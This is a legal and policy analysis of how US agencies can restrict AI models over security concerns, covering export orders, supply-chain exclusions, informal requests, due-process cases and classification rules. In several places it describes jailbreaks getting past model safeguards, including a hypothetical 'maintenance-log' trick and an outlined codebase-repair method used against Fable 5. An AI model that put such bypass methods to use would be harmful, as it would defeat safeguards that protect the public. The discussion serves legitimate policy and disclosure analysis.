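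The Secretary of Commerce must first write an assessment and give other agencies 21 days to comment. If the Secretary still wants to act, the department prepares a written Initial Determination and gives the agencies at least another 21 days' notice before serving it on the company. The Initial Determination must explain why the technology meets the legal test, provide information about the factual basis, and propose either a ban or measures that would make a ban unnecessary. The company has 30 days to dispute the facts or offer remedies, in up to 50 pages. It can also ask for a meeting, which the department may refuse. The Secretary then seeks the other agencies' agreement and normally issues a Final Determination, which must address the company's submission, within 180 days of serving the Initial Determination.

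The Commerce Department added the duty to explain the factual basis in December 2024, and said in its notice of the change that this was a way to make responding easier for companies.

The Commerce Department's first ban of this kind was on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The Justice Department referred the case in August 2021. The Commerce Department sent Kaspersky a subpoena in May 2022, met the company twice that year, and served the Initial Determination in October 2023. Kaspersky briefed officials in December and replied in writing in January 2024, and the department announced the ban that June. The National Law Review puts the process at nearly three years. Kaspersky kept selling its products in the United States during the review.

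The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives three reasons: Russian law can compel Kaspersky to help the security services, its software can collect sensitive data from customers' computers, and it could be used to install malicious software or hold back updates. The bureau relied on what Kaspersky and the Russian state would be able to do, and did not have to prove that Kaspersky had done any of it. Much of the cited evidence came from Kaspersky's own website and licence agreements, so the company could check and dispute it. When Kaspersky claimed that staff in Russia saw only data that could not identify anyone, officials pointed to licence terms covering device identifiers and location. They sent Kaspersky a detailed reply to its arguments in an appendix, which they kept from the public because it contained the company's business information.

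In a case about a jailbreak, the developer would have less to check, because the evidence might be a laboratory's test record or an intercepted message. The rules give the developer no right to see information the government holds. The Initial Determination may rely on classified information but must not contain or refer to it. The developer could therefore answer every point in the document and still lose because of evidence it did not know existed.

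The Secretary can also depart from these procedures if following all of them would probably cause "unusual and extraordinary harm" to national security, provided the departure is tailored to that harm. The same rules already include something like the export letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Is-informed" notices* allows individual notices to makers of internet-connected vehicles and importers of certain hardware for them, but does not cover AI models.

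### The two procurement powers

The government can also refuse to buy a model. This does not stop the developer from selling to others, but it can cost the developer a good deal of business, including with contractors that use the model in government work.

Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, allows the Secretary of Defense, or the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force, to exclude a supplier from certain contracts for national security systems. The official must determine in writing that this is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The determination may be classified. To withhold the reasons, the official must also find that disclosing them would be riskier than not disclosing them. The department then tells the affected parties only what it must to carry out the exclusion. The section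 gives the supplier no right to reply, and secrecy also restricts later review of the decision.

Congress receives much more. The department must send the relevant committees a summary of its risk assessment and explain why it rejected milder measures. Until December 2024, the law also required two senior officials to make a joint recommendation based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress replaced that requirement with a simpler duty to consult relevant officials. The supplier had no part in the earlier process either, but fewer people now have to agree with a finding that the supplier cannot see.

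The second power, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and civilian agencies can also use it. As Congress enacted it, an agency must normally tell the supplier that it is considering an exclusion, disclose the information behind the recommendation as far as national security and law enforcement allow, and give the supplier 30 days to oppose it. In an urgent case, the agency can act first and give notice as soon as practicable afterwards.

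The Defense Department used the 2018 Act against Anthropic three months before the export order, during a dispute over how the military could use its models. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) reports that the department notified the company on March 4 that its products posed a supply-chain risk, with immediate effect. Anthropic had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the decision and did so on March 9. When an exclusion takes effect on the day of the notice, the supplier cannot use the 30 days before it is excluded, so the protection they offer depends heavily on how readily officials may call a case urgent.

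### Requests and the unpublished framework

Officials can avoid all these rules by asking a developer to cooperate. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

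Officials are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, points out that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer cannot insist on seeing the assessment of its own model. She also notes that the NSA's director can designate a model even if its developer has not volunteered. She accepts that the test questions should stay secret, but objects to secrecy that also covers the standard itself and leaves no meaningful way to challenge a designation.

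The order's section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, but the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department used export law to impose its licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after President Trump signed the order.

The order left officials to define a covered frontier model by August 1 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On August 4 the White House went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). People briefed on the meetings said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. Axios reports in *Scoop* (2026) that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It was also unclear which trusted partners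 would get early access, or whether they could include foreign governments (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes a worry that companies outside those meetings will not volunteer, because they know too little about what they would be joining. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has since sued four agencies for the details. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the group argues that the public knows almost nothing about how officials select companies or what legal authority they rely on. The National Cyber Director's office refused a records request in October, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, despite the lawsuit.

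The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also describes it as licensing in practice. Kessler's warning that his bureau has tools to use against developers who stay out and Tillipman's argument that agencies can favour participating companies when they award contracts both support that view. But the framework gives companies less protection than export licensing does. When the Commerce Department refuses an export licence, it gives the company a written notice, a legal basis and 20 days to respond, whereas a company that agrees to an informal request has no right to any of these.

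OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest example so far. On June 26 the company announced that it would first release the model only to a small group of partners, as the government had requested. It had already shown officials what the model could do. OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" and said it had told the government about the partners' participation. Other accounts give officials a larger role. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government vetted the partners, and PYMNTS says the administration approved them. The law firm HSF Kramer cites reports that the limit would last while officials evaluated certain security concerns.

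The government has not published a legal basis, a finding or conditions for this request. Officials may have told OpenAI a lot in private, perhaps more than they told Anthropic, but other developers cannot learn from the case what would lead to the same request. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, called the system for approving models "opaque, almost vibes-based".

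### One report, three routes

Suppose a cloud company discovers that requests written like maintenance logs get past the classifier on Larkfield's model, Tern. On day 0, it sends the government a report that Larkfield has not seen. The table shows when Larkfield would learn each of the five things officials could disclose.

In the first column, the Commerce Department sends an is-informed letter on day 1. Larkfield's licence application enters the system on day 5, the bureau decides on day 60 to deny it, and the notice arrives on day 65. The second column assumes that Larkfield has a Chinese parent company, so the supply-chain rules apply. The department writes its assessment at once, and the other agencies use both of their 21-day periods. This timeline is far faster than the one in the Kaspersky case, in which the Initial Determination came more than two years after the referral. In the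 third column, an official calls Larkfield on day 1 and asks it to limit access to Tern.

| | Letter, then licence application | Supply-chain rules | Informal request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Day 1 | Day 42 | Perhaps never |
| Stated concern | Day 1 | Day 42 | Probably day 1 |
| Finding | Day 65, unless officials consider it too sensitive | Day 42, if unclassified | When officials choose |
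| Evidence | No right to see it | Some of the facts on day 42, but no right to the report | When officials choose |
| Conditions for lifting | Day 65, if any change would help | Day 42, if officials propose measures short of a ban | When officials choose |
| Reply due | Day 85 | Day 72 | No deadline |
| Restriction starts | Day 1 | About day 86 at the earliest | When Larkfield agrees |

The supply-chain rules give Larkfield the best chance to correct a mistake before it loses any sales, but Tern stays on the market with a working jailbreak for almost three months. The letter stops foreign access immediately, but the engineers may not learn what to fix until day 65. With the telephone call, officials could describe the maintenance-log trick to the engineers on the first afternoon, but Larkfield would have no rule to cite if the officials declined to explain.

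If the government had learned of the trick from an intercepted message instead, it would have to leave the message out of the Initial Determination without indicating that anything was missing. The bureau could also leave the message out of the licence notice, but would still have to include any change that might lead it to reconsider. Larkfield might then learn that Tern must block requests written like maintenance logs, but not who had sent them or how the government knew.

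## What due process requires when the evidence is classified

A restriction on a product can be unconstitutional even if a statute lets officials impose it without giving reasons. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process protects companies as well as people. So even if the export rules allow the Commerce Department to send Larkfield a letter with no finding in it, Larkfield can argue that the Constitution entitles it to more. Courts have heard similar arguments from alleged terrorist groups, a wind farm company, Chinese manufacturers and Anthropic. They have usually held that the government must disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a reply. None of these cases concerned an export order, and it is uncertain whether the same rule would apply to one.

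### The balancing test

A court first asks whether the government has taken away a liberty or a kind of property that the Constitution protects. If it hasn't, due process does not apply, however unfair the procedure was. If it has, the court decides how much procedure was due, using a test that the Supreme Court set out in Mathews v. Eldridge in 1976. A judge weighs:

- the private interest at stake;
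- the risk of a mistake under the procedure that officials used, and how far extra procedure would reduce it;
- the government's interest in keeping its procedure, including the burden of adding to it.

In that case, officials stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court upheld this, largely because the officials' decision depended on written medical reports. But before stopping the payments, the officials had told Eldridge their reasons and invited him to reply in writing. He received more explanation than Anthropic did in the June 12 letter.

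Suppose the evidence against Tern is the government laboratory's record of its 20 attempts. Larkfield's interest is its income from foreign customers, which counts for more the longer the restriction lasts. The risk of a mistake is considerable, because the laboratory may have tested an old version. Larkfield's engineers could discover this within minutes of seeing the version number. The government has a strong interest in stopping the maintenance-log trick today, but very little interest in hiding the record from the company that built the model. On those facts, a fair balance would let officials restrict Tern immediately and require them to send Larkfield the record the same day.

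If the evidence were an intercepted message, an agency could lose its source by disclosing it. A judge would probably let officials withhold the message, though perhaps not the description of the trick. Courts do not put numbers on these considerations, so the outcome depends a good deal on who weighs them.

### The Ralls wind farms

In 2012 Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, close to a Navy training area. It completed the purchase before notifying the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases for security risks. The committee ordered Ralls to stop building, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the wind farms. Neither the committee nor the President showed Ralls the evidence of a threat.

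Ralls sued, and the case reached the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to government agencies. Henderson (2014) wrote for the court in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* that the order had taken property that Ralls fully owned under state law. The government argued that Ralls had given up its protection by not seeking approval before the purchase. The court disagreed, because the government cannot weaken a property right just by announcing that it may take the property later.

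The court could not review the President's conclusion that Ralls had to sell, but it could decide whether the procedure had been fair. It held that Ralls should have received notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut that evidence. Ralls had been able to make its case to the committee, but without seeing the evidence it had to guess which points to address. The court also held that officials did not have to disclose classified evidence. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

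The rule is easy to apply because a document is either classified or not. But it gives officials a lot of control, since the same executive branch that restricts a product also decides what to classify.

### From terrorist lists to a list of companies

The D.C. Circuit had developed this rule in cases about terrorist groups. When the Secretary of State designates a foreign terrorist organisation, banks must freeze its American funds, and supporting it becomes a crime. In 2001 the National Council of Resistance of Iran and the People's Mojahedin Organization challenged a decision to designate them as a single organisation. The court found that the Secretary had followed the statute but violated due process. It held that once the Secretary had tentatively decided to designate a group, officials had to notify the group, disclose the unclassified material they proposed to rely on and accept at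 least a written reply. They could postpone these steps only by showing a "particularized" need for delay.

The People's Mojahedin returned to court in 2010, after the Secretary refused to remove it from the list. This time the group had submitted its own evidence before the Secretary decided. The court held that this did not satisfy due process, because the group had not seen the unclassified record while officials were still compiling it and so could not respond to it.

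The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, went further in 2012. The Treasury had frozen the assets of Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Oregon. The court accepted that the Treasury could do this without warning, because a warning would give the charity time to move its money. But officials later told the charity only one of their three reasons. They also did not try to offset the unfairness of using classified evidence, for example by writing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. The court held that both failures violated due process but had not affected the result.

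In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied its rule to a technology company, Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. In January 2024 the Defense Department had put Hesai on its yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. Hesai sued, and that October the department withdrew the listing and immediately listed the company again, partly on new evidence, without first showing it the unclassified material. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) held that due process required the department to disclose that material and give Hesai a meaningful chance to respond before making the listing final.

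Neither the law behind the list nor Section 744.22, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic, expressly requires notice. A developer can therefore cite Hesai to argue that the Constitution requires it.

Hesai first had to show that the department had taken something that due process protects. It relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which damage to reputation counts if it comes with a change in legal status. In the classic example, a 1971 case, a police chief posted notices in liquor shops forbidding sales to a named woman. The notices shamed her and took away a right that everyone else had. Similarly, the list labelled Hesai a military company and barred it from certain contracts, grants and loans. The court did not require Hesai to name a particular contract it had lost.

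The government argued that companies would use advance notice to hide their ownership or move assets into new entities. Judge Garcia found this unconvincing for a publicly traded company that already knew officials were watching it. The judge contrasted the case with one in which police seized a yacht without warning because the owner might have sailed it away.

The government also argued that Hesai hadn't said what evidence it would have submitted. The court held that Hesai did not have to, because nobody could know how it would have answered material it had never seen. This ruling is more favorable to companies than the Ninth Circuit's approach to Al Haramain. It matters for AI developers because they can rarely say how they would rebut an undisclosed test.

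Hesai stayed on the list despite its victory. As in both terrorist-designation cases, the court left the designation in force while officials corrected the procedure. A developer could likewise win the right to see the evidence and still be unable to sell its model.

### Anthropic's win in California

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department produced a detailed ruling on what the government should tell an American AI developer before acting against it. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to drop its contractual bans on using them for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

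On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In a formal letter that arrived on March 4, Hegseth cited section 3252 and stated that the company's products presented a supply-chain risk and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

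Anthropic learned the factual basis only after it sued. A four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, contained the whole analysis. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable its model, Claude, or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

Anthropic answered that once a Claude model is running on the department's systems, the company cannot access it, change it or shut it down. The model does not take updates as ordinary software does, so Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department would test before deciding whether to install it. The government offered no evidence against this account. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* that the risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding", which Anthropic could have cleared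 up if officials had told it of their concerns.

Lin used the Mathews test and relied on the Hesai decision, issued nine days earlier. She found that the company had a protected interest in its reputation and its right to compete for federal work. She accepted that a genuine and urgent security interest could weigh heavily in the government's favor, but found no urgency. The department was still negotiating with Anthropic, and on March 4 Michael emailed that the two sides were "very close here". Hegseth had also allowed the department to keep using Claude for up to six months.

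Anthropic and the department had been exchanging emails about the contract since December. Lin held that these emails did not count as notice, because the company knew only that officials disliked its terms, not why they considered it a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department might face the same objection if it argued that its calls on June 12 gave Anthropic adequate notice, but it would have a better answer because those calls conveyed at least the outline of the finding.

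The government also argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or sue after the designation, and that section 3252 lets officials limit what they disclose. Lin replied that officials need a strong reason to postpone due process until after a designation, and that following a statute does not excuse them from following the Constitution. She noted that the government had filed the entire administrative record publicly, so a need for secrecy could not explain the lack of notice. Because the record was public, the case did not test what due process requires when officials do have secrets to protect.

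Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had violated section 3252, and she set the designation aside. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its model. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in Anthropic's other case. If control was Hegseth's real concern, correcting Michael's mistake might not have changed the decision. But courts require notice partly because nobody can be sure beforehand whether a correction would change the outcome.

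### Anthropic's loss in Washington

Hegseth had also used section 4713, and a company that challenges an exclusion under that law must go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic asked the court to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, and three judges refused on April 8. Their order did not decide whether the exclusion was lawful (*D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The judges thought that Anthropic's interests "seem primarily financial" and that the company wanted an earlier hearing mainly to keep its contracts.

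According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of a court managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. This comparison reveals little about due process, because a court asked to suspend a decision considers different questions from one deciding whether the decision was legal. But it does show that judges may give little weight to a developer's lost income when the developer asks for quick relief.

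The court did agree to hear the case quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". By June 4 Anthropic had received the department's decision on its request for reconsideration. On August 19 its lawyers sent the judges a new decision as further authority, presumably the Hesai ruling from the day before.

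On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under either the statute or the Constitution. Anthropic's due process claim therefore failed too.

Much of the opinion concerns what a "supply chain risk" is. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. Henderson, who had written the Ralls opinion, dissented only on the meaning of the statute, so no judge on the panel wrote in favour of Anthropic's due process claim.

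The two courts reached opposite results on nearly the same facts, but they applied different statutes, and only section 4713 has its own notice procedure. One panel of the D.C. Circuit cannot overrule another, so the Hesai ruling still binds that court. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

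### Whether an export order takes anything protected

If a developer challenged an order like the one of June 12, the government would probably first argue that due process does not apply. Courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. In 1904 the Supreme Court rejected the claim of an importer whose tea government inspectors had refused to admit. It reasoned that the inspectors were deciding whether the importer had a right to bring in the tea, so refusing it took no property. By the same reasoning, an export licence is a permission, and the department takes nothing from a company by requiring one.

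*SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) also helps the government. The court rejected the due process claim of DJI, a drone maker on the same list as Hesai. DJI could have relied on its exclusion from government contracts, as Hesai did, but on appeal it argued only that the stigma of being listed had broadly shut it out of its trade. The court disagreed because DJI had lost some customers but still led the drone market. The June 12 order covered two of Anthropic's models, so if the company had relied only on lost sales, a court could easily have answered that it still had other models to sell.

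The developer has several replies, and the first is the argument that worked for Hesai. The order imposed a legal burden on Anthropic that its rivals did not share, and David Sacks wrote publicly that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix a safety problem. This case is weaker than Hesai's because the Commerce Department sent its letter privately, Anthropic announced the order itself, and there is little disgrace in having a jailbreak when testers find one in nearly every model.

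A developer could also claim that the order took its property, as Ralls did. Anthropic had customers who were already using the models, and its foreign employees could not work with them. But Ralls had to sell its wind farms, whereas Anthropic kept its models and lost only some ways of using them. The government would call that ordinary regulation. Lin did not decide whether Anthropic had a property interest in its federal contracts, so her ruling offers little help.

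The developer's best reply may be that the order was about more than exports. Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too, and according to one reporter, Lutnick said this was the purpose. If a court accepted that account, the old rule about foreign trade would not explain why the department could stop sales inside the United States without a fair procedure. But the argument depends on a single report of a private conversation, and on a court looking past the order's wording.

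A smaller developer might have a stronger claim. If Tern is Larkfield's only product and most of its customers are abroad, the letter could put it out of business. In the DJI opinion, Garcia cited a dairy company that sold almost entirely to the government and effectively had to close after officials decided it "lacked integrity". Larkfield would still have to show that the letter damaged its reputation as well as its sales.

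### Urgency and deference

Even if the developer has a protected interest, the government can argue that it had no time to give notice. Several companies had already warned officials about Fable 5, and each hour of discussion gave someone else a chance to use the jailbreak. This argument is more specific than the one about evasion that failed in the Hesai case, and a judge who did not understand the technology would hesitate to call it wrong.

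Anthropic could reply that the officials had some time. They heard about the problem a day before they sent the order, and they could have emailed their unclassified evidence before the first call. Anthropic also could not have hidden the flaw, as the yacht's owner might have hidden the yacht, because officials already knew about it. News of the jailbreak might have spread, but officials could have reduced that risk by asking a few people at the company to keep the details confidential.

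Urgency also delays the developer's right to an explanation rather than ending it. If officials had to restrict Fable 5 on Friday, they could still have sent the evidence on Saturday. The government could respond that it nearly did this, since it began going over the evidence with Anthropic's engineers that Monday. A court might well accept those meetings as a fair chance to respond, but the government's argument would be stronger if the department had recorded what it disclosed and had been required to consider Anthropic's answers.

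The government would also ask for deference. According to CCIA, the majority in Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case thought the Defense Department deserved "more deference" on national-security assessments. A court is unlikely to decide for itself whether a jailbreak is dangerous. Judges usually defer to officials about the size of a threat, but they defer less about whether a company should have had a chance to reply. In the Ralls case, the court could not review the President's decision but still found the procedure unfair.

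If a court applied the rule to the June 12 order, Anthropic's rights would differ from one piece of evidence to the next. The government has not announced what it classified, so the middle column is a guess.

| Possible evidence | Classified? | What Anthropic could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's report | Probably not | The report, if officials relied on it |
| Reports from the other companies | Probably not | The reports, perhaps without those companies' trade secrets |
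| Results of government tests | In part | The unclassified results |
| The NSA's assessment | Probably | Nothing under the Ralls rule, but perhaps a summary in California |
| Information about a China-linked group's access to Mythos | Probably | The same as for the NSA's assessment |

Anthropic had already seen what it believed was Amazon's report, so the test results might have been the most useful new information. They would show which version officials had tested and how often the method worked.

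### When all the evidence is classified

If every document is classified, the Ralls rule still requires officials to tell Larkfield that they are restricting Tern and to let it reply, but they don't have to show it any of the evidence. Larkfield's lawyers could send the department a long defence of Tern's classifier without knowing that the concern was a foreign army's front company.

It is unclear whether the Constitution lets the government rest a restriction on classified evidence that the developer cannot see. In its 2010 decision on the People's Mojahedin, the D.C. Circuit noted that it had never decided the question in a terrorist-designation case, because the unclassified evidence had always been enough to support the designation. But in Jifry v. FAA, in 2004, the same court let the government revoke two Saudi pilots' American licences on the basis of classified evidence that the judges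 read and the pilots did not. Passenger safety weighed heavily in that case, and officials would surely make a similar safety argument about a dangerous AI model.

In the western states, the Al Haramain ruling gives developers more. Officials who rely on classified evidence must at least consider providing an unclassified summary or giving access to a lawyer with a security clearance. They can still refuse if any summary would expose a source. For Tern, one sentence describing the maintenance-log trick could be enough.

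In the DJI case, the government kept part of its explanation secret, as well as evidence. The department's report had a section on how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but officials blacked out everything except the heading. The lower court upheld the finding using other, public parts of the record. The D.C. Circuit reversed that part of the ruling because a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. It told the lower court that it could read the secret section and consider whether DJI or its lawyers should have some access. A developer could use this ruling to stop government lawyers from inventing a public justification later. But the court based this part of its decision on the ordinary rules for reviewing agencies, not on due process, so it did not hold that DJI had a right to see the section.

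A judge who reviews the evidence without the company's help can check whether it supports the finding, but may not notice a technical mistake. If officials had classified Michael's memorandum, Lin would have read that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, and no engineer would have known to tell her that it couldn't. But the department could still have shown the memorandum to Anthropic without making it public. The company already had a Top Secret facility clearance, so some of its staff could presumably have read it and pointed out the error.

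## Deciding which parts of a finding can be kept secret

Courts have usually let a company see the unclassified evidence against it, so how much the company learns depends largely on what officials classify. A finding is rarely entirely secret. Some sentences might expose an agent or an interception, while others only describe what the model did. An official who wants to explain a restriction has to separate the two kinds, sometimes within a day, under rules that were not written for AI models.

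### What officials may classify

Most of the classification rules come from President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, confirmed in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that this order still defines them. Except for nuclear weapons information, Congress has left classification almost entirely to presidents, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

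An official can classify something for the first time only if all of these conditions hold:

- the official has the authority to classify;
- the government owns the information or controls it, or someone produced it by or for the government;
- the information fits one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources and methods, technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security;
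- the official judges that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

An official can use the last condition to sort a finding sentence by sentence. The official should be able to explain what would go wrong if each sentence were disclosed. "The unit would change its codes" is a reason to classify. The order forbids classification if the official has significant doubt about the need for it, but gives nobody a right to enforce this in court.

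Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate the authority in writing can classify information. A laboratory engineer without that authority who produces a worrying result must protect it and send it to an agency that has the authority. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

Most classification is derivative, meaning that someone copies or summarises classified material and must carry its markings over to the new document. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, officials made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones. So if a Commerce Department official summarised an NSA assessment for Anthropic, the summary would probably be classified too. To send it to people without clearances, the official would need the NSA's agreement, or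 NSA guidance showing that what remained was unclassified.

Information from an allied government needs extra care, because the order presumes that disclosing it without permission damages national security. Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. If the institute had given American officials a result in confidence, the officials would probably have had to ask the British government before telling Anthropic.

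The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide violations of the law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If a government laboratory tested an out-of-date version of Larkfield's model, Tern, officials could not classify the version number to hide the mistake. But they might classify the whole test record for a legitimate reason, which would also hide the mistake.

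Larkfield would struggle to challenge that decision. Only people authorised to hold classified information can bring a formal challenge within the classification system. A cleared Larkfield employee who had attended a briefing could do so, and the order protects challengers from retribution. Anyone else has to ask the agency to review the document for declassification. Under procedures that ISOO (2026) restated in August, that person can appeal to an interagency panel if the agency has not decided within a year, or has not answered an internal appeal within 180 days. Both periods are much longer than the eighteen days that the restriction on Fable 5 lasted. The panel has more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because agencies missed their deadlines. It also won't consider an appeal while a federal court has the same issue before it, so a developer that sues may lose this route.

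### When a private company discovers the jailbreak

The government could easily meet the ownership condition for a test run by CAISI or by a laboratory it had hired. The condition is harder to meet when a private company discovers a jailbreak, as Amazon's researchers did in the Fable 5 case. If Amazon volunteered their report, it was not produced for the government. Officials have a slightly better argument that it was if Amazon was answering a request for feedback, as one person told Politico.

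Officials could also argue that the report came under government control when Amazon handed it over. The order does not define control. In an earlier policy on software flaws, the U.S. government (2015) told agencies to classify or specially handle flaws that private companies had disclosed to them, so officials have long assumed that they can protect such reports. But the government controls only its own copy. Amazon could still describe the method to Anthropic unless it had agreed to keep it secret, and reportedly did so promptly.

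The government can more easily classify what it adds to a private report. The NSA's assessment of the bypass was the government's own work, and so was any intelligence about who else was using it. Officials can also classify a combination of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something the separate facts don't. A jailbreak report and a list of customer accounts might each be harmless, but a file that matched them could show which accounts an agency was watching.

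Officials would also have had trouble describing the damage from telling Anthropic about the method. On the night of the order, Anthropic published an outline of it, which was to ask the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. A leak does not automatically declassify information, but it makes it harder to argue that disclosure would do further damage. Anthropic later wrote that every model it had tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government's testers could easily have repeated the comparison.

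### The reasons for withholding

Protecting an intelligence source is the strongest reason to keep something from a developer. Officials can often protect the source by describing what the model does and leaving out how they know. This works less well when only a few people know the method. What the developer does next can also expose the source. If Larkfield searched its records, found the foreign unit's accounts and closed them all on the same afternoon, the unit would wonder who had tipped the company off. Repairing the classifier would reveal less, because developers routinely fix jailbreaks.

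Delay can also destroy evidence. Anthropic requires Fable customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. If officials took six weeks to decide what they could tell the company, the records showing who had used the method might already have been deleted.

Officials keep some tests secret, such as those under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), because a developer could train its model on the questions. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, agrees with Tillipman that this does not justify hiding the standard, and wants officials to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the evidence they require. A developer whose model is already restricted needs more detail, because its engineers can't repair a failure they have never seen. The testing laboratory could split the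 prompts that got past the safeguards into two similar halves, give the engineers one half, and keep the other for the retest. The model would then fail the retest if the developer had only taught it to refuse the prompts in the first half.

Someone can exploit a flaw before the developer repairs it only if the model is still running. Once Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off, nobody could use the jailbreak on it. The same prompt might still have worked on another company's model, which would be a reason to warn that company before anyone published the details.

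Officials may also have promised confidentiality to the company that reported the flaw. Amazon told Axios that it does not share the details of its discussions with the government. Officials should keep such promises, because companies that expect exposure may stop reporting. But a promise does not by itself make the information classified, and it usually protects the reporter's name and business secrets, not the technical steps. Officials could ask the reporter for permission to disclose the steps, or rewrite them to omit the name. Larkfield would like to know the name because a rival might exaggerate the flaw, but its engineers can test the method without knowing who reported it. The reporter's identity matters more if it had unusual access to the model, for example as the cloud company that hosts it, and officials should then disclose that access even if they withhold the name.

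### How the government decides whether to report a software flaw

US agencies already make a similar decision about ordinary software. When an agency discovers a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret to break into an adversary's computers. Since 2010 the government has had a procedure for making this choice, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" means the agencies' competing interests.

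Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* sets out the steps in the original charter. The agency that discovers a flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work. If the agencies cannot agree, a review board votes. The agency has seven business days to carry out a decision to disclose. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign adversary are using the flaw. The board can also tell only selected organisations, or alert the maker by unspecified "indirect means".

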